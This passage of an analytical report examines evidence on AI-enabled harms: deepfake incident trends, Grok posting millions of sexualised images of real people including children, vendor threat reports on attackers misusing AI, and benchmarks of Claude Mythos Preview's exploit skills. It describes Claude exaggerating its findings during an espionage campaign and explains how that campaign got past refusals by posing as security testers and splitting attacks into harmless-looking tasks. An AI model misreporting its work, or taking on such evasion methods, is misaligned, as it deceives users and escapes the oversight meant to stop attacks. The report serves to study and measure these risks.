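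Here the big jump comes in January 2023, when the raw counts also rose, and March 2022 is not a break. The database gained only about ten incidents (0.7 a month) in the 15 months before that jump, so a few extra submissions could have moved the date. In other checks, the main break falls in September 2021 or February 2022. The September date came from a rerun with the same stated settings as the main analysis, which makes the exact month even less certain.

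The finer split also weakens the claim that the risk stayed high for 43 months. In the last eight of those months, incidents were more frequent than ever, but the adjusted level was back near average because the exposure index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really fell or the index grew faster than the incidents.

The index is a weak measure of exposure. It adds up the "stars", or public bookmarks, that GitHub users have given eight deepfake projects, and halves the weight of each star every two years. People may star a program out of curiosity and never run it, and a fraudster can use one every day without starring it. The index also doesn't cover commercial websites. Its eight projects were the most popular in December 2025, so it leaves out any tool that was popular in 2018 and then disappeared.

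### Tools that arrived after the shift

Abraham and colleagues write that the March 2022 shift coincided with the mainstream release of Roop and FaceFusion, but project records show that Roop appeared 14 months after the shift and FaceFusion 17 months after it. A copy of Roop's code on git.struchkov.dev (2023) dates the first version to 28 May 2023, and the paper's list of tools also dates Roop's viral spread to 2023.

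The two programs therefore came too late to have caused a shift in March 2022 or even the jump in January 2023, though they may have helped to keep incidents high afterwards. No one has established what caused the shift, so it is not evidence that a new capability drove the harm.

Greater attention might explain part of it. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was imprecise (p = 0.121) and the true effect could be zero. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no such adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes in 2023 from contributors looking harder for them.

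### Cheaper, better or new

Roop looks mostly like the spread of an existing capability. Its early instructions, which survive in a copy on GitHub, describe it as an experiment in improving existing techniques and credit the insightface project for the library it builds on. Roop's developer made that technology easier to use.

But the first model that could make a convincing video of someone from one picture rather than hundreds had a new capability, regardless of who later put it into a simple program. An expert with the software of 2017 probably could not have made such a video of a person who had only a single photograph online.

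One way to decide such cases is to specify the task, including the starting material, the time allowed and the quality required, and ask whether any earlier system could have done it at any price. Face swaps in recorded clips of film stars have been possible for years, so cheaper versions are the spread of an existing capability. Swapping faces during a live video call was a new capability when it first appeared, because nobody can edit a conversation before it happens. The popularity of live swaps with fraudsters in 2024 and 2025, through a program called Deep-Live-Cam, is largely the spread of that capability, since the older DeepFaceLive could already swap faces live.

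When deepfakes become more realistic and cheaper to make, the change often involves both a new capability and the spread of an existing one. The best possible fakes improve, which moves the capability frontier, while fakes as good as last year's best become cheap. Most victims probably encounter the cheap ones.

Low cost can also create a new harm. Suppose a blackmailer sends people fake pictures of themselves, and one in 1,000 pays him $2,000, so each attempt brings in $2 on average. If he has to pay an artist $200 per picture, the scheme loses money and he never starts. At ten cents a picture, he profits, on average, from each extra person he reaches. The artist could have made the pictures all along, so the first case of a harm does not prove that the ability behind it is new.

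### Grok and the effect of distribution

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. Users can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and Grok then received large numbers of requests to undress women and children.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. That is a 14-fold rise, though these totals include harmless pictures. The newspaper used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

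The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, including 101 images of children, which implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children in all, give or take a fifth for sampling error.

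Both totals depend on what counts as sexualised. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and its criteria did not cover consent. Yet one entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. A second entry, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), covers the same episode and has the same date, so a count of entries would record some 3 million images as two incidents.

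The ability was not new, even for Grok. In May 2025 Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that when users replied "remove her clothes", Grok would refuse to make women fully nude but would put them in lingerie or bikinis. Dozens of people seemed to be doing this. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* describes two later developments, a new X feature and a trend for AI bikini pictures. None of the image counts compares Grok's quality in the two periods, so a better model may also have contributed.

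Company policy mattered too. A Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review noted that OpenAI and Google had stricter rules about what their chatbots would generate. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. X then barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. The technology remained as capable as before. However, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private, where outsiders could not count them.

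The episode is therefore strong evidence that distribution alone can multiply a harm. For comparison, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more effort to make than pictures, but people also had to seek out the site, whereas Grok was already part of a social network they used every day.

### Fraud without a denominator

Deepfake scams are harder to analyse because fraudsters do not publish their output. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many Americans exposed to deepfake investment scams lost money in 2024 and 2025. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The 2025 entries could represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims.

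The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has better figures, but they cover investment fraud in general. It received about 48,000 complaints in 2024, with losses of $6.57 billion, and about 73,000 in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. Its 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints (6%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $632 million in losses.

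That 6% is probably too low, since victims may not know that a video was fake. It also can't show a trend without an equivalent figure for 2024. Most fraud is never reported to the authorities. In older American surveys, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a consumer organisation.

Mengesha and colleagues judged that harm from the scams and exposure to them, measured as the number of attempts, were probably both rising. They could not establish which was rising faster, so they left the scams unclassified. Their best guess was that exposure was growing faster, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting fakes. That guess relies on cybersecurity industry figures, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake attempts against call centres, that do not measure investment scams.

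Voice-clone fraud is slightly easier to measure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data on age with surveys of how many people encounter scams, which would at least give an estimate of the population at risk. But this supports only a weak classification, because people can report that they received a suspicious call but may not know whether the voice was cloned.

### Banning the product

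The European Union (EU) responded to sexual deepfakes by banning AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers agreed on the ban after the outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), and it began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell systems that are designed for nudification or that lack reasonable measures to prevent it. The second condition matters most for general products like Grok. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among suitable safeguards. The EU has also required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, but a label does little to help someone whose fake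 nude is circulating at school.

It is too early to measure the ban's effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December.

Abraham and colleagues argue that rules work when they reach the platforms where deepfakes spread. They found a large fall in their adjusted measure after TikTok changed its policies in August 2020, and no clear fall after the EU's AI Act came into force in 2024. The TikTok result is weak evidence because it compares the three months before the change with the three months after, when the database was gaining less than one deepfake incident per quarter on average. The events on X in January 2026 support the argument better, because a single company could cut the number of public images within days.

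No company has that control over software that people run on their own computers. Roop's developer has stopped updating it, but the program still works, and by May 2025 GitHub users had made 6,742 copies of the project.

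## Attackers using AI: faster old methods or new ones

Hackers who use a commercial AI model leave a record with the company that runs it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic search these records for accounts used for hacking, ban them, and describe selected cases in threat reports. These reports can show what an attacker asked the AI to do, which analysts can then compare with what attackers could already do without AI.

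### From old workflows to new malware

Attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). The company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, some of which ran scams or propaganda. One Chinese-speaking group, for example, used ChatGPT to polish deceptive emails in several languages and to fix bugs in its tools. In the three hacking cases it described, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given anyone a new offensive ability.

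OpenAI asked whether attackers got anything from ChatGPT that they couldn't have found in public sources. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline. A model can add nothing new by this standard and still help attackers a lot. If a hacker needs 40 hours to work something out from public guides but only one hour with a chatbot, she learns nothing secret from the chatbot, yet she can do it 40 times as often. OpenAI also couldn't check what people did with the code after copying it out of ChatGPT.

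A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains, because some malicious programs now queried a language model while they ran. Most malicious programs carry fixed instructions, which antivirus software can detect. A program that gets new instructions from a model could look different on every computer.

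Google listed five malicious programs with AI features, two of them experimental and three that it had seen in real operations. A Russian government-backed group used one of these three against Ukraine. It used an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it, to generate commands for collecting documents and details about the victim's computer. This way of obtaining commands was new, but the commands were ordinary ones that the programmer could have written in advance.

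OpenAI studied accounts on its own service, while Google studied malicious programs wherever it found them, so the difference between their conclusions is not evidence that attackers changed in a month. When Google examined misuse of its own Gemini models, it too found several cases that resembled the productivity gains it had reported in January 2025.

### A flaw that nobody had reported

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day attack program that Google believed someone had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular tool for managing computer systems and let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Criminals planned to use the program on a large scale, but Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped them.

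Based on the code, Google had high confidence that AI had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw. The program contained long explanatory comments like those in tutorials, a neat textbook layout, and a severity score that a model seems to have invented. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, and it cited no record of a conversation with any other model.

The comments and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but much weaker evidence about who found the flaw. The program would look the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google's argument for discovery by AI is that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, a kind of error that conventional scanners tend to miss and language models are increasingly good at spotting. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but skilled people find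 such mistakes too.

Even if AI did find the flaw, the ability was new only to criminals. Google already had an AI agent, Big Sleep, that searched for unknown flaws so developers could fix them. The May case looks like an existing capability spreading to people who were likely to abuse it.

### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for a trend across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, the American nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, or aims, such as avoiding detection or stealing data. They recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

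Most attackers wanted help with preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and 84% used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others in a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
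|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, other intelligence about the attacker |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can help with the request, and a product that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm from the AI's involvement |

Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, although analysts often multiply such factors. An account that scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact gets 60 by addition and 0 by multiplication. They wanted to avoid missing such cases, since someone who has built working malware deserves attention before there is a known victim. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

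The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the second. If the accounts were split roughly evenly between the two periods, chance would almost never produce such a large difference. The median number of techniques was 16 in both periods, so attackers were not using Claude for a wider range of tasks. Guru and colleagues argue that they were using it for more dangerous tasks, especially work inside victims' networks.

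The changes in technique look too small to explain the jump in scores. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also found that the most common techniques hardly changed, and that throughout the year attackers relied on AI mostly in the early stages of an attack. Much of the rise may therefore have come from other scored factors, such as an attacker's apparent skill or the product they used. The study doesn't give average scores for each of the three parts in each half-year, which would help to settle this.

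The share above a cut-off can also jump when scores rise only a little. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average rise of about six points would increase the share from 33% to 56%.

Some of those points could come from the choice of product. The vulnerability part of the score is highest for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for programming access to the models, because both can automate actions. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. If, for example, using it added ten points and the share of accounts using it grew from 60% to 100% between the half-years, the average score would rise by four points even if the attackers' aims and the models' abilities stayed the same. However, accounts that used only the chat interface, only programming access or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Either the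 product makes little difference to the score, or the chat users scored higher on other parts of it.

Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but this can't be inferred from the percentages. If 174 of 520 accounts had been medium risk or higher in the first half-year and 175 of 312 in the second, the shares would match the reported 33.5% and 56.1%, though the number of such accounts would have grown by only one.

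They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts went from about 0.5 in the first half-year to about 1.3 in the second. Detection could explain the whole change only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times as likely to catch riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement, but a smaller one is quite likely. Anthropic improved its detection of hacking after discovering an espionage campaign in September 2025, around the start of the second half-year.

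The study sorted what attackers did into a catalogue of known techniques, so it could not have found a new one. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent running a whole attack, the feature that made the espionage campaign unusual.

### The espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

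The group built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude and passed the results from one stage to the next. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each task looked harmless on its own. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

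Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. But some of that work was worthless, because Claude often exaggerated its findings. It reported passwords that turned out not to work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

The group used ordinary techniques. It relied mostly on free security-testing tools, and Anthropic described the group's own programming as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". In the later study, GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, more than the median of 16 techniques. But dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in scores.

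GTG-1002 nevertheless received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute this to an AI agent linking the stages and deciding what to try next. They are probably right that this was the important difference, but the score is not independent evidence for it. Anthropic published the score seven months after its report on the campaign, and would have been very unlikely to adopt a scoring method that ranked its most alarming case in the middle.

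### A new ability or a new scaffold

The scaffold was new, since the group built it. It is harder to tell whether the campaign also depended on a new capability, because an older model might have carried out the same attacks with the same scaffold.

In a hypothetical attack, a model must complete 20 steps in a row and gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete all 20 about 1% of the time. If a scaffold detects every failure and lets the model retry the step once, with the same chance of success, the success rate per step rises to 96% and the attack works 44% of the time. A better model that got 96% of steps right on the first attempt would do equally well without the scaffold.

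| Steps the model gets right | Scaffold allows a second try | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 80% | 1% |
| 80% | Yes | 96% | 44% |
| 96% | No | 96% | 44% |
| 96% | Yes | 99.8% | 97% |

An investigator who sees only the attacks can't tell whether a better scaffold or a better model is responsible. In either case, an attack that almost never worked now succeeds nearly half the time, although no single step is new. To separate the two causes, evaluators have to test the old and new models both with and without the scaffold. Anthropic published no such comparison for the espionage campaign, although researchers later re-tested older models on work done by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

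The timing suggests that the scaffold mattered a lot. In a case Anthropic identified in June 2025, only about three months earlier, people still directed the AI closely. Models can't have improved very much in that time, but a well-funded state group could easily have built better software than an ordinary criminal. Still, the scaffold would have been little use with a model that couldn't work through long tasks without constant help. Most likely, models had gained this ability some time before, and GTG-1002 was among the first to build the software needed to use it for espionage.

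If so, holding back the next model would not have prevented the campaign. Anthropic had a better chance of stopping it by noticing that many harmless-looking requests added up to an attack. The company has since begun developing ways to detect accounts that use AI to carry out many steps of an attack autonomously.

### The scaffold spreads

In February 2026, Google reported that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building AI agents. By September, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), GTG-1002's way of working was common among the attackers Anthropic investigated and had spread to every class of them, from state agencies to lone individuals. Public projects such as PentAGI, which anyone can download for free, now do much of what the scaffold did.

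This is the spread of a scaffold, and it changes who can carry out a large attack. In one case, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used AI agents to search security products for flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory.

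The attackers in these two cases found previously unknown flaws, which goes beyond exploiting known ones faster. But searching for unknown flaws is an old practice, and AI mainly let small groups do much more of it. Anthropic assesses how much AI helps attackers by looking at speed, scale and depth, but it can only guess what the same people would have achieved without AI. It chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

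In November 2026 Google announced what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, and attacked computers that didn't have the update. No person approved the main steps, as GTG-1002's operators had done in their attacks. Someone still had to set up the system, and stolen data on its server suggested a particular interest in French websites.

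Attackers have exploited outdated software for decades. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, only much faster and on a larger scale. His view is close to OpenAI's from a year earlier, even though AI now does far more of the work. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

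Counts of attack programs are also becoming less useful. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of an October update that fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Anyone who counted them would have concluded that attackers had become far more capable, when the main change was that bad code had become easy to produce.

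The number of zero-days that attackers used is a better measure. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then 22 in August. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws. But August is only one month, the total includes flaws that people found without AI, and Google can count a zero-day only after somebody notices the attack.

### What the companies cannot see

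Each AI company sees only the use of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's data would then understate what the most capable attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different stages, and the automated system that Google discovered used both commercial models and models that ran on the attackers' own computers. A company that supplies one of several models may see only a few harmless-looking requests and miss the attack.

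The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers. OpenAI found that one Russian-speaking malware developer used several ChatGPT accounts, while the French-speaking activist described by Anthropic ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study may therefore belong to fewer than 832 people, and other attackers may be hidden behind legitimate customers' accounts.

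Nobody knows how many attackers there are, or how many of them use AI. By September 2026, Hultquist thought it safe to assume that all of them did to some extent, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, the share of attacks that involve AI no longer indicates how much AI contributes, because an attacker who asks a chatbot to correct an email counts the same as one who has an agent run the whole operation.

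The companies are also judging their own products, and their interests differ. OpenAI benefits if people believe its models give attackers nothing new. Google sells security services, and Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence, so both have some reason to emphasise the threat.

Anthropic used Claude to grade attackers' technical skill for its risk score. When Guru and colleagues removed this grade, the ranking of the accounts barely changed (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96). This supports the score's ranking of the most dangerous accounts, but it doesn't show that the trend over time is reliable. If Claude had started giving higher grades for the same skill during the year, scores would have risen while the ranking stayed much the same. Anthropic could check for this by rescoring the accounts from both half-years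 with one fixed version of its detection and grading systems, and by having outside experts grade a sample.

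## Claude Mythos Preview: testing whether older models could do the same

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic first gave access to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

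Withholding Mythos would protect very little if attackers could already do the same things with older models. Researchers therefore tried to repeat Mythos's results with models that anyone could use.

Anthropic did make some comparisons with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues asked both models to turn known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos 181 times. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, each model had 250 attempts, so the success rates were 0.8% and 72%. Every attempt started from a crash that someone had already found, and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

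In another test, the models searched about 1,000 open-source projects for inputs that would crash them. Mythos caused at least twice as many crashes of the two mildest kinds as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic designed and ran both tests, but the two models had the same task in each, so a better scaffold is unlikely to explain the difference.

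### The British government's tests

The first outside results came from the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the institute's tests are short tasks in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

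The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview by finishing the network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. The difference between the two Mythos versions could easily be luck, since a gap at least this large would arise more than a third of the time if they were equally good. But the later version also finished a second network that no model had finished before, so it probably was better. A model's abilities can therefore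 jump between versions that share a product name.

GPT-5.5 is not an older model, so its result doesn't show that the ability existed before April. The result does weaken the case for restricting Mythos, because GPT-5.5 was already on public sale, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out.

The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Nobody knows by how much, because the institute had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

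None of these tests included active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least take over small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks.

### Small models shown the right code

The sceptics' best evidence came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported the results of showing small or cheap models the code behind two of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted.

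All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully recovered a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in a similar system, OpenBSD, though another came close. A third model had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but rated the OpenBSD code as sound.

Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security work lies in "the system, not the model". On this view, models could already recognise such flaws, and Anthropic elicited this existing capability better by building a scaffold that pointed a model at the right code and checked its answers.

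A single success with an older model can be strong evidence because it proves that the ability already existed. But the models AISLE tested had a much easier task than Mythos faced. Someone who already knew where the flaws were had picked out the relevant code, and the prompts contained hints. For FreeBSD, they explained which value came from the network, and for OpenBSD, they directed the models towards the comparison that goes wrong.

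Many of the models also couldn't tell broken code from sound code. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six of them both the original FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They reported a flaw in the original in all 18 runs, but also in the repaired version in 12 of 18, and only one model was right every time.

A false alarm rate of two thirds would make a search almost useless. If one piece of code in 1,000 had a serious flaw, the models would report 666 false flaws for every real one. The false alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary code, since the models were tested on repaired code that closely resembles the broken version. Still, a "flawed" answer from these models meant little without a separate check.

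AISLE did not build a working exploit either. It asked the models how they would attack FreeBSD, and several gave plausible plans, but nobody tested them. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

### Searching without being told where to look

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws. When given the whole file, the models named the right part of the code as their main finding in only 3 of 80 attempts. They did much better when given just that part, especially for FreeBSD, where the three leading American models recognised the problem in all 24 attempts.

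This supports the objection to AISLE's first experiment, but it doesn't show that older models couldn't find the flaws. Each model had only eight attempts per flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight, but its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Mythos found it in about 1,000 runs that cost almost $20,000 in total. Semgrep did not test Mythos, so nobody knows how it would have done in eight attempts.

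David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models more tools. The models could search the file, read related code and submit one finding, which a second stage then checked. Each model made three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. When the models failed, it was usually because they settled early on other suspicious code.

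The result for Claude is hard to use because the technical name given for the model belongs to Claude Opus 4, which is almost a year older than Opus 4.7. The result for Kimi K2 is more informative. It had found the FreeBSD flaw every time AISLE showed it the right function, but missed it in all three attempts when it had to search the files. Its earlier success had clearly depended a lot on AISLE choosing the function for it.

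AISLE then tried to replace the preselection with software. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scaffold that gives a cheap model one file at a time. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18. One small model, which had raised a false alarm in every run on the repaired code in the first experiment, raised none with the scaffold. However, Fort counted only reports about this flaw, so the models may have raised other false alarms in the same file.

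| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant code, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Whole file, simple prompt | 2 of 40 attempts | 1 of 40 attempts, in part |
| Whole file, with search tools and a check | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |
| Whole file, with a briefing and repeated review | 13 of 18 attempts | Not reported |

AISLE also ran its scaffold over the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE's staff examined the best 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. The project's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. AISLE's tests that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

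These new finds are better evidence than the old ones because nobody could have hinted at flaws that were still unknown. They show that cheap models could find real flaws in important software with the right scaffold. But Fort did not claim that the scaffold had found the OpenBSD flaw, so the cheap models may still have missed the subtler kind of flaw that Mythos could find.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

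The evidence for a new capability is stronger for exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The models also received the fix for each flaw, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. Automatic checks recorded how far each model got, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

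Mythos fully succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the other eight models fully succeeded on any flaw with the same scaffold, though GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Many of the other models stopped making progress long before the 300-turn limit, so running out of turns doesn't fully explain their failures.

Anthropic reported a similar gap on another set of 898 known flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos exploited 157 of them in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in both benchmarks. For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley received the transcripts and verified the results.

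Training data may include descriptions of known flaws, and a newer model may have memorized more of them. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on 12 flaws in financial programs that became public after all the models' training data ended. Mythos exploited all 12 and stole $35 million in simulation, compared with about $20 million for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its lead was much smaller than in the other two benchmarks.

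XBOW, a company that attacks clients' websites to test their security, found a clear but smaller improvement. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when both worked inside XBOW's scaffold, and 55% fewer when they could also read the website's source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. Mythos was also expensive, and XBOW could often get better results for the same money by giving another model more time.

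Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that people had disagreed so much about the two models partly because some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the older benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between them.

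Even the lower end of that interval conflicts with the view that frontier capabilities "remain on trend", which the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, expresses in *The AI Security Landscape*.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing gave participants up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Users also reported different results. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had with Opus 4.6, while Mythos found only one minor flaw in the heavily tested program cURL.

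Most of the companies in this dispute reached conclusions that suited their business. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, found that the model mattered. AISLE, which can use anyone's models, found that the system around them mattered more. Semgrep found that AI worked best when conventional software first picked out promising code, which is close to what its own product does. XBOW, which sells tests of live websites, found that access to a live website mattered more than access to the source code. All of them may be right about the tasks they chose, but their findings depended largely on that choice.

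### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers don't know how well an older model can perform at its best, so they can't easily tell whether their tests have reached that level.

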